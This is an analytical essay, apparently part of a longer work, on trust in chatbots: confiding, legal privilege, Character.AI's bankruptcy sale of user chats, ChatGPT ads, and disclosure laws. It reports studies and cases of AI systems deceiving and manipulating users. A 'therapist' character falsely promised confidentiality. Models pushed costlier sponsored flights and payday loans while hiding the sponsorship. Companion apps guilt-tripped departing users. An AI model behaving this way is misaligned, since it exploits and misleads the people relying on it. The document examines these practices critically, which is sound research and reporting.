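*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, argues that research on attachment supports reading the protest over GPT-4o's removal as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That seems too narrow. Someone who had built a business around GPT-4o had lost something practical, and customers can reasonably object when a company removes, without notice, something they were paying for. A user could also both grieve for the model and have a sound complaint about how OpenAI treated its customers.

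The protests are less useful for judging whether trust in a chatbot transfers to its maker. Users' fondness for GPT-4o clearly did not protect OpenAI from their anger, but the company had just taken the model away. To learn whether a likeable chatbot improves its maker's reputation, researchers would need to know what these users thought of OpenAI before August 2025. One post does suggest that affection for the chatbot could win back some goodwill for the company: "I forgive you if you keep 4o forever". The user offered OpenAI forgiveness, as people do to a friend who has let them down, but only on the condition that it kept the model.

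Protesters who called OpenAI greedy were also asking it to let them keep using its product. Like Baier's customers after the poisoning scare, they had little choice, because only OpenAI could give them GPT-4o and another company's chatbot would not have been the same to them. Lai describes an earlier study of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some users thought of their companion as something that could move, so they tried to recreate it on another service. Others believed it belonged to that one app and mourned it as dead.

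## What happens to secrets that people tell a chatbot?

A user who wants to take an AI companion to another service probably wants it to remember what she has told it. That may include things only a close friend would otherwise know, and the company holds it all in her customer record. Who may read, keep or sell that record depends on the company's terms and on the law. This became a practical matter for millions of Americans in late 2026, when Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, went bankrupt and put its users' conversations up for auction.

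### Why people confide in a machine

People often keep a secret because they fear what the listener will think of them. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of opening up and tried less hard to make a good impression.

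Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Human Bonds*, interviewed 12 users of the companion app Replika, who found it supportive and nonjudgmental. Confiding in it did much to make the relationship closer. But a chatbot's inability to judge doesn't always make it easier to confide in. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, mention an earlier study in which people were more likely to admit embarrassing sexual behaviour to a human than to a chatbot, perhaps because some secrets are only worth telling to someone whose acceptance means something.

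A chatbot also seems more anonymous than it is. It has no friends in common with the user, and she can talk to it alone without seeing anyone's face. But she usually has an account, and the provider can link her words to it.

Finally, a chatbot can seem to confide in people, which may lead them to confide in it. People tend to reveal more about themselves to someone who has done the same. In *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), Youngme Moon tested whether this also happens with a computer. Her computer asked people personal questions, such as what had been the biggest disappointment of their lives. For some participants, it first "revealed" something about itself, for example that it could run at up to 266 MHz but was rarely used to its full potential because most people's programs didn't need that speed. These participants gave more intimate answers, even though the computer had claimed no feelings.

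Moon's experiments belong to the same tradition as the politeness experiment that Heyselaar failed to replicate, so the result needs some caution. However, Cox and colleagues cite several more recent studies that support it, in which a chatbot that revealed things about itself led users to do the same. But the Replika users benefited emotionally from confiding without expecting any mutual exchange, so people may not need a chatbot to reveal anything about itself if it listens well.

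### Do people tell a humanlike chatbot more?

Studies conflict on whether people confide more in a chatbot when it is more humanlike. Cox and colleagues describe one study in which people gave better answers to a chatbot whose replies were more relevant to what they said. In another, people told a chatbot less about their health if its small talk beforehand had been more relevant. In a third, participants shown two imaginary financial chatbots were more willing to share information with the factual one than the humanlike one.

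Cox and colleagues tested different ways for a chatbot to refer to earlier conversations. Once a week for three weeks, 169 people talked to a chatbot about flossing their teeth. One version quoted what they had said the week before, such as "My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss". Another paraphrased it, and a third referred to the earlier conversation only in general terms. People found the versions that quoted or paraphrased them more engaging and more intelligent than the third.

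People whose chatbot quoted their own words worried more that it was collecting too much personal information than people whose chatbot made only general references, but their answers were no shorter. This fits a pattern in which people worry about privacy but keep talking, although the evidence is thin. Only one of the six privacy questions produced a clear difference, which could be chance, and average concern was low in every group. Answer length is also a crude measure of how much people confide, and few people have anything secret to say about floss.

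The researchers suggest that a direct quotation may make people more aware that someone is storing their data. If so, it works like the chatbot's picture in the Dutch customer service study, which reminded people of the organisation behind the chatbot. Paraphrasing made the chatbot seem attentive without clearly raising the same worry, even though the researchers stored everyone's answers. A provider that wants users to keep talking therefore has a reason to make its chatbot seem to remember what they said as a friend would, without drawing attention to the stored record.

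### What a confidant owes, and what a provider owes

Friends rarely need to ask each other to keep a secret, as Baier's account of unspoken limits suggests, but a friend also has to judge when to reveal one. If a man confides that he plans to kill himself, a good friend will probably call his family. Her discretion depends on her character and her feelings for him, so she can't transfer it to anyone else.

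A chatbot provider must keep the promises in its terms and privacy policy and follow the law. It may store conversations, let staff review some of them, or use them to choose advertisements. It may also train new models on them. According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Character.AI acknowledges in its training disclosure that it does this and that the data may contain personal information. Jones points out that a model can retain such information and that outsiders can sometimes recover it. Deleting a conversation therefore may not remove everything the company has made from it.

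Chatbots can also promise confidentiality. When two consumer groups tested Character.AI, a character posing as a therapist told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Jones quotes this from a court filing by state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states. There was no therapist, and the company's policy was quite different. A user who believed the character would have had the misplaced expectations that Schneier's argument predicts.

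### Secrets in court

A real therapist offers legal protection as well as discretion. *Privilege* is a rule that lets people keep certain confidential conversations out of court. In the United States, it covers what clients tell their lawyers and, in federal courts since a 1996 Supreme Court decision, what patients tell their psychotherapists. It doesn't cover what people tell their friends, so a court can order a friend to repeat a secret. The friend may have forgotten some of it, but a chatbot provider can produce the exact words and the date.

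As of December 2026, users can't count on legal privilege for what they tell a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of this in July 2025, saying that people were telling ChatGPT things they would tell a therapist or lawyer. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that privilege did not protect what a man facing fraud charges had written to Claude about his defence. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that the man could not reasonably have expected confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose conversations to others.

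In the same month, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a litigant who had no lawyer hand over material from ChatGPT. It relied on a separate rule that protects people's preparations for a lawsuit. Some conversations with chatbots are therefore legally protected, but because the user was preparing for a lawsuit, not because the chatbot was treated as a confidant.

Courts can also order a company to keep or hand over the conversations of people who have nothing to do with a case. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. That requirement ended for new conversations in September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI fought both orders, so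 even a provider that wants to keep its users' conversations private may be unable to.

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character.AI's users could invent a character, talk to it and publish it for others. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that they treated these characters as friends, therapists and romantic partners. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a manipulative, humanlike chatbot had drawn him into a sexual relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The company has since settled her lawsuit and several others. In 2025, it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella).

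The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts, and often sell its assets, under a court's supervision. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* quotes a sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, who cited high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and potential investors' worries about litigation. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

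Disney offered $20 million to license some of the company's technology. The offer did not include users' conversations, which anyone who wanted to run the service itself would also need.

Under American bankruptcy law, a company can sell personal data if the sale is consistent with its privacy policy. Otherwise, the court must first hear from a *consumer privacy ombudsman*, an independent expert who advises on the risks to customers, and consider whether the sale would break other laws. Character.AI argued that its policy permitted the transfer. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), by the anoni.net community, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. Three days later, the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. By 18 November, the official had appointed Lucy Thomson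 as ombudsman.

Meanwhile, Character.AI had found an opening bidder for the rest of the business, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that this company was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain debts. Even if none of the cash was for the brand, the app or the AI models, the offer came to less than 48 cents in cash for each of the more than 21 million American accounts in the data.

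Character.AI and the buyer signed a contract on 16 November. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes its terms. The sale depended on a court order allowing users' conversations to move to the buyer without anyone's further consent. The order also had to free the buyer from liability for anything that had happened between users and characters before the sale. Character.AI made promises to the buyer about consent, age checks and minors, but these would lapse when the sale closed. The contract did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after that.

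### The states object

A bipartisan coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. More than 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to people registered as minors. Some of the conversations were sexual exchanges with children. In others, users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Character.AI had linked each conversation to the user's profile and IP address and given risk scores to users it flagged.

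The risk scores show how a record differs from a friend's knowledge. A friend who worries about someone can call him, and others learn of her worry only if she tells them. Character.AI may have had good reasons to flag users at risk, but its scores were now among the things for sale.

The attorneys general objected that nothing would hold the buyer to the privacy policy users had accepted, so the buyer could ignore requests to delete data and could resell it. They also argued that the sale would break the law. Federal law forbids companies from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission, and Character.AI had told all its users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They said any sale had to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data.

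Character.AI tried to keep secret who was financing the bidder, Smirks and Pangs, arguing that the information was commercially sensitive. On 24 November, the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder only on condition that the company name the backer. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

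Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company values the winning bid at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million, so the figures are probably compatible. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

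The company also said it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or associated data to the buyer. It denied that the deal was a sale of user data to a data buyer. It said it was transferring the information only because the service was being transferred, so that users could keep their accounts, characters and past conversations.

As of 5 December 2026, the sale is not final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. The judge could still add privacy conditions to the sale or reject it.

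### What protected the users?

Character.AI has a point about continuity, because many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for years, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest. A buyer that deleted every conversation would protect users' privacy but destroy something they valued. But a buyer can keep the service running and still accept limits on what else it does with the data. The company says that Smirks and Pangs is committed to high privacy standards, and that commitment protects users much more if the court order makes it binding.

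The protection users have received so far came mostly from institutions, and none of it came from the characters' warmth or promises of secrecy. The judge forced the disclosure of the backer's identity, and an independent ombudsman is reviewing the sale. Character.AI announced that it would leave out minors' accounts after the states demanded protection for children's conversations. The company did not say the states' objection was the reason, but the timing makes some influence likely.

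The exclusion also leaves gaps. Roughly 19 million American accounts remain in the sale, including those of adults who confided in a "therapist". The states wanted to protect conversations that people had as minors, but the company's announcement mentions only "accounts of under-18 users", and someone who was 16 in 2024 is now an adult. Children who gave a false age may also have adult accounts.

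The sale also includes AI models, and the states asked the court to exclude any that were trained on the sensitive data. Jones notes that American regulators required something similar in 2022, when they made the weight-loss company WW destroy any models it had built with data from children under 13 in its Kurbo programme. According to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, the states separately objected to Disney's licence. A licence can leave out the conversations but still cover technology the company improved with them.

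Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called bankruptcy a way to get out of privacy obligations for free (AI Weekly, reposted on the center's website). She is right that a company's promises become less reliable when it fails, but she is too pessimistic about this case so far, because the court and the states have already won some concessions. Even a user who completely trusted Character.AI's managers would have had to consider who might own the company next.

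The genetic testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in 2025, had about 13 million customers. According to a case summary by Midpage (2025), a nonprofit founded by one of 23andMe's founders won the bidding with an offer of $305 million. The company had told customers that it might transfer their data if it sold its assets. An ombudsman recommended asking customers to opt in first, but the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale without requiring this. 23andMe had never promised that DNA data would stay with the company, even if customers expected it to.

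### Did users think their secrets were safe?

Several attorneys general have spoken on behalf of Character.AI's users. Phil Weiser of Colorado said that families "never imagined" an auction of their conversations, and Anthony Brown of Maryland said that children had trusted the chatbots with their deepest fears. Both claims are plausible, but nobody appears to have surveyed users before the bankruptcy about who they thought could read or sell what they wrote. The size of the record shows that people confided on a large scale, but not whether they took the characters for friends, trusted the company, or knew the risk and accepted it to have someone to talk to.

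Some of the secrets people seem to tell a chatbot may be fiction. If a user invents a crime while role-playing with a mafia boss, a stranger who reads the conversation later might not be able to tell that it was made up. The record could therefore be harmful in a way that a friend's knowledge would not be, because a friend would know it was a game.

If the sale goes through, researchers could learn from what adult users do next. People who thought of their conversations as private should be more likely to delete their accounts than people who always saw them as a company's data. But those most attached to a character may stay even if they feel betrayed, because deleting the account would mean losing the character.

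## Can a company use trust in its chatbot to sell things?

A company can profit from its users' trust by keeping their conversations to itself and charging other companies for a chance to reach those users. This creates a conflict of interest, because a user asks the chatbot for advice that suits her, but the company that writes its instructions earns more if she buys from a sponsor. Schneier was thinking of such conflicts when he called internet services double agents.

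Recent experiments show that a chatbot can sell very effectively when a company tells it to, and that most people don't notice. It is much less clear whether people buy because they trust the chatbot as they would a friend.

### How advertising in ChatGPT works

In 2024, Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). But OpenAI was losing billions of dollars, and on 9 February 2026 it began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. By the end of August, ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More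 Countries* counted 83 countries and put the number of advertisers in late August at only 20,000.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which only logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see ads. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads she has responded to, so someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Each ad is labeled "sponsored" and appears separately from the answer. Ads can't appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics, and advertisers don't see anyone's chats. Users on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

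OpenAI has since moved ads further into the conversation. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a language model that infers what a user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. In October, OpenAI introduced picture ads that can appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports that the company was also testing ads that appear while the chatbot works on a reply.

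*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google also shows ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and extended these ads to desktop computers in May 2025. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat histories to personalise ads.

### Who could check OpenAI's promise?

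When OpenAI announced its test of ads in ChatGPT in January, Altman wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT resembles a newspaper whose advertising department has no say over the news.

A user can see that somebody paid for the ad, but not whether the payment affected the answer next to it. Researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, and compare how often the answers recommend an advertiser's product. That might reveal a large bias, but a small one would be hard to find because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next and depend on what it remembers about the user. OpenAI can inspect the instructions and training behind the answers, and so could a regulator or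 auditor with access, but OpenAI's statement doesn't mention any outside body that does this.

In March, the company reported that ads had not affected its "consumer trust metrics". It did not publish the figures or explain what it had measured. Even if it had, figures on whether people still trust ChatGPT would not show whether they are right to trust it.

Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, advertisers can benefit from users' trust. An ad for a lender may seem more credible beside good advice about debt, and the ads a user sees can depend partly on what she has confided in the past. The promise also covers only OpenAI's own service. A travel website that builds its assistant on a language model can tell it to favour airlines that pay.

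### Choosing a free book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a company uses a chatbot conversation to sell things. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500 to receive after the study. A program randomly selected a fifth of the books people saw and treated them as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

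About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books near the top. The other four were chatbots, which ran on five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether the system had favoured any books, and if so, which.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
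|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels and told to hide what it was doing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Accuracy here is the share of the books a person named that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, which accounts for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which book it had promoted.

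The label made little difference. People in the fourth group knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and they could see which ones, yet more than half still chose one. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues chose group sizes that could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, so they may have missed a smaller effect of the label. But even with a 10-point drop, people would have chosen sponsored books about two and a half times as often as if they had picked at random.

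The way the chatbots persuaded people may explain why. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often linked it to the reader's tastes. They also described the other four books flatly or added caveats, and a reader couldn't learn the reason for this from a label on the sponsored book. Conversations in which the chatbots played down the alternatives more were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, although this is only a correlation.

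The books were free, so people had little to lose by taking the chatbot's advice. Salvi and colleagues tried to measure how much people valued their choices by offering them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasive chatbots had created genuine conviction. That seems generous, since the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40 and most people in every group preferred the dollar. People might well resist more if they were spending their own money or choosing something that mattered more to them.

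### Users who missed the label

A label can also fail because people don't see it. Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and told 179 people that the study was about its personality. The participants spent about half an hour using it for tasks such as planning meals, drafting a cover letter or writing a story. Some got ordinary answers. For others, the chatbot built a profile of the user from the conversation and added relevant products to its answers, either with no label or with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

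Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the people who got ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." About half of those who were shown the "Sponsored" link said they never noticed it, and only three or four people clicked on it.

The chatbot got its highest ratings for helpfulness and credibility when it ran on GPT-4o, the better of the study's two models, and included unlabelled ads. This version rated higher than even the one without ads. People trusted the chatbot less when its ads were labelled. Only about 30 people used each combination of model and advertising, so these comparisons are rough. They suggest that people may trust a company's chatbot less if it labels its ads honestly, which would give the company a reason not to label them.

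Several people who wanted fewer ads asked the chatbot to stop showing them instead of opening the link, though the chatbot couldn't change the company's policy. They may have done this because it was the easiest thing to try, but it also fits the earlier research on source orientation, in which users mostly thought about the machine in front of them and not the company that controlled it.

### A flight at twice the price

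The chatbots in the bookshop were firmly instructed to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a gentler instruction would be enough. They told 23 language models to act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. One version of the instructions included the line "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". A simulated customer then asked for a flight to Mumbai, and the model could recommend either a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $699.

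Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers with well-paid jobs, such as surgeons, and to 49% of those in less privileged circumstances, such as warehouse workers.

The instruction left the models free to recommend the cheaper flight, and some usually did, so following instructions doesn't fully explain why others pushed the more expensive one. Customers may, however, expect a booking website to push certain flights. Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest helped in most cases, but it mostly made things worse with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini. Even a well-meaning company therefore can't assume that such an instruction will help without testing it on its own assistant.

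In another test, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. Every model sometimes suggested the sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but in about 65% of these cases the models did not reveal the sponsorship. That figure is shaky because a language model judged the replies. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test with other models and had three language models judge the same replies, one found hidden sponsorship in 5% of them and another in 34%.

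To see what such advice could cost, take an illustration with prices from the middle of each range, $1,350 and $600. Suppose the assistant recommends the sponsored flight half the time, as GPT-5.1 did, and that 40% of customers follow its advice without looking further. (The 40% is invented, since no real customers took part.) The average overpayment is then

$750 × 0.5 × 0.4 = $150 per customer.

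One customer in five pays $750 too much, and the others pay nothing extra. If the website gets a 10% commission on sponsored tickets, it earns $135 from each of those sales, or $27 per customer. Customers lose an average of $150 each, more than five times what the website gains.

### Asking for a table

Customers may be able to protect themselves easily by adding a short request to their message. Maier and colleagues tested this by repeating the flight test on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The most effective request was to list every flight in a neutral table first and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With it, the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 1.0% of the time on average, down from 46.9%. The rate for the two OpenAI models fell from 53.0% to zero. In the illustration above, the average overpayment would drop from about $140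 to $3 with the ten models.

The request asks for a table and also tells the assistant to choose by price. A customer who knows what she wants and can see all the options hardly needs advice. Such a request would be harder to write for a choice between therapists or between books, because no single number determines which is best. In an ordinary conversation, the user also doesn't have a complete list of options, so a chatbot could leave the cheapest one out of its table.

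Asking the assistant to drop its role and act as the customer's independent adviser worked less well. The ten models still recommended the sponsored flight 20% of the time, and the request made almost no difference for two of them.

The defence also works only if customers are suspicious enough to ask for a neutral comparison, and people who trust an adviser as a friend are the least likely to do so. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching the trick in schools, which would be cheap, but people who have learned it may still forget to use it during a pleasant chat.

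In a further test, Wu and colleagues simulated users in financial trouble, such as one who said she was a few hundred dollars short on her rent. They instructed the models to promote two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when the models believed it was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did so, but the nine other models suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time.

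When Maier and colleagues repeated this, the two OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender or payday loans in all 200 trials, and the ten other models did so in 958 of 1,000. Their program counted any mention, even a warning. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to be sure. Companies have since replaced many of the models in both studies, and newer ones may behave differently.

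### When users say goodbye

A company can also profit from trust in its companion app by keeping users chatting, since people who chat longer are more likely to pay for a subscription and give the company more data. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues had an artificial user chat with several companions and then say goodbye. Five popular apps, including Replika and Character.AI, answered an average of 37% of the goodbyes with an emotional appeal to stay. Some companions tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and some hinted at something the user would miss. Others ignored the goodbye or described grabbing the user by the arm.

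In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, appeals like these made people up to 14 times as active after saying goodbye. The increase is so large partly because people normally do very little after a goodbye, so it may amount to only a few extra messages. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Many recognised the appeals as manipulative and said they would be more likely to stop using the app.

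These appeals come closer to exploiting friendship than anything in the shopping experiments. Trying to make a user feel guilty for leaving makes sense only if she feels, at least for a moment, that she owes the companion something, which people don't feel toward a search engine. But hinting that there is more to see depends least on this feeling, and it also works in television trailers and news headlines. A sixth app, designed for wellbeing, made no such appeals, so companies can evidently build a companion without them.

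### Does it matter that the seller seems human?

These studies show that persuasive conversation works and that users often don't notice the sponsor. None of them varied only how humanlike the chatbot was, so they don't show that personal trust is the reason. To show that, researchers would have to find that a more humanlike chatbot sells more.

The nearest comparison in the bookshop is between the search engine and the neutral chatbot. Both put sponsored books near the top, and the difference between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the instruction to persuade matters far more than the conversational format. That counts against the idea that people will accept whatever a chatbot shows them just because it talks. It is weaker evidence about warmth, because the neutral chatbot acted as a shop assistant rather than a companion.

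In the same experiment, however, the share of people choosing the book over the dollar fell more among chatbot users than search engine users after the researchers told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. It fell by only 1.2 percentage points with the search engine, which could be chance, compared with 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and about 5 with the persuasive ones. People may have wrongly expected more loyalty from something they had talked to, as Schneier's argument predicts. But the gap between the search engine and the neutral chatbot is only two points, and people may have minded sponsorship less on the search engine because they already expect paid results there.

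A few earlier studies varied how human a chatbot seemed. Tang and colleagues describe one that looked at humanlike features, ad style and interactivity, and found that interactivity had the strongest effect on how people received the ads. In another, people felt less in control with a chatbot than with a website, especially if the chatbot was machine-like, and this made them less satisfied. Neither study directly tested whether people follow biased advice from something that feels like a friend. Reani and colleagues' experiment on investment advice found no significant difference in trust between "David" and "bot#156". It comes closer to such a test, but no one had paid for the chatbot to favour a product.

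People may follow a chatbot's advice for reasons that have little to do with friendship. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study compared the chatbot to a summary of search results. Someone who thinks of it that way trusts it to be competent and neutral, like a reference book. A sponsor can exploit that trust just as well as the trust people place in a friend.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a persona to the flight test. Real customers would talk either to a warm assistant that remembered their last trip or to a plain one, and both assistants would have the same instruction to favour a sponsor. If personal trust helps sell flights, more people should buy the expensive flight from the warm assistant without checking the price. The warm assistant's customers should also be angrier when they learn who paid for the advice.

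## Does it help to tell users that they are talking to a machine?

Suppose the woman choosing between a three-year and a five-year loan saw a notice above the conversation: "You are talking to an AI." She almost certainly knew that already, but the notice doesn't mention that the lender pays the chatbot's provider for referrals, which she may not know.

A user may wrongly believe that a chatbot is human or that it is on her side. An *identity disclosure*, a notice that she is talking to an AI system, can correct only the first belief. To find out whether the chatbot is on her side, she would need an *interest disclosure*, a notice of who runs the system, who pays for an answer and what the provider does with the data. Lawmakers who regulate chatbots have so far concentrated on identity disclosure.

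### Can people tell without a notice?

People who open ChatGPT or a companion app have chosen to use AI, and few of them mistake it for a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot. At least 98% of each group, including the one that saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the group without a label wrongly remembered seeing one.

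People are much worse at recognizing AI where they expect to meet other people. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked online in groups of three, some of which included AI agents. Afterwards, they judged whether each teammate was human. They said yes 52% of the time for AI agents and 56% of the time for humans, so they were practically guessing.

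In 2019, Luo and colleagues tested a bot that made sales calls to customers of a financial company. The bot sold as much as skilled staff when it did not disclose that it was a bot, but sales fell by almost 80% when it did so at the start of the call. Those customers had assumed a human was calling, while most people who use a chatbot today make no such assumption. This limits what the experiment shows about chatbots, though it is often cited as proof that disclosure destroys trust.

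*Disclosure By Design* (2026) warns that the cues that once helped people recognize machines are disappearing, especially in speech, which exposes people to fraud. It proposes that AI models should disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks directly. This rule seems sensible because it helps users who are in doubt without interrupting anyone else, though it doesn't help people who never think to ask.

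### What four laws require

As of December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and China all have rules on telling users that they are talking to a machine. The rules differ a good deal in whom they cover and how often users see a notice.

| Law | Services covered | Who gets a notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Everyone, unless it is obvious that they are dealing with AI | From the start of the first interaction |
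| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | All users if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, and any user the company knows is a minor | At least every three hours for known minors; no set interval for adults |
| New York, companion law | AI companions | Every user | At the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if it continues |
| China, interim measures | Services that imitate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction | Every user | No set interval, but again in a pop-up if the user shows signs of dependence |

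The European rule is the broadest. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The only postponement was for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, which older systems had until 2 December to meet. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay did not cover chatbots that talk to people.

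A provider doesn't have to tell users that they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to an observant and reasonably well-informed person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's figures suggest that it is obvious with most chatbots, but the Commission wants companies to read the exception narrowly, so many will presumably add a label to be safe.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Adults may never see a notice under this law if their app is plainly a chatbot. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and tell them to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

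New York requires the same blunt notice for every user. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the section of the law that requires this, the notice must state "that the user is not communicating with a human". The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs.

China's measures, in force since 15 July 2026, also require companies to remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Law firms disagree about who should see this reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) limits it to users who show signs of excessive dependence. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation of the measures, contains no such condition, so on that reading the reminder applies to everyone.

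None of these disclosure rules requires a company to say who pays for an answer or what it gains from the conversation. European data protection law, among others, requires companies to explain how they use personal data, but they usually do so in a privacy policy that few people read. China's measures go further and restrict how companies use the data. Unless the law provides otherwise, a company needs the user's consent to share conversations with anyone else, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in them.

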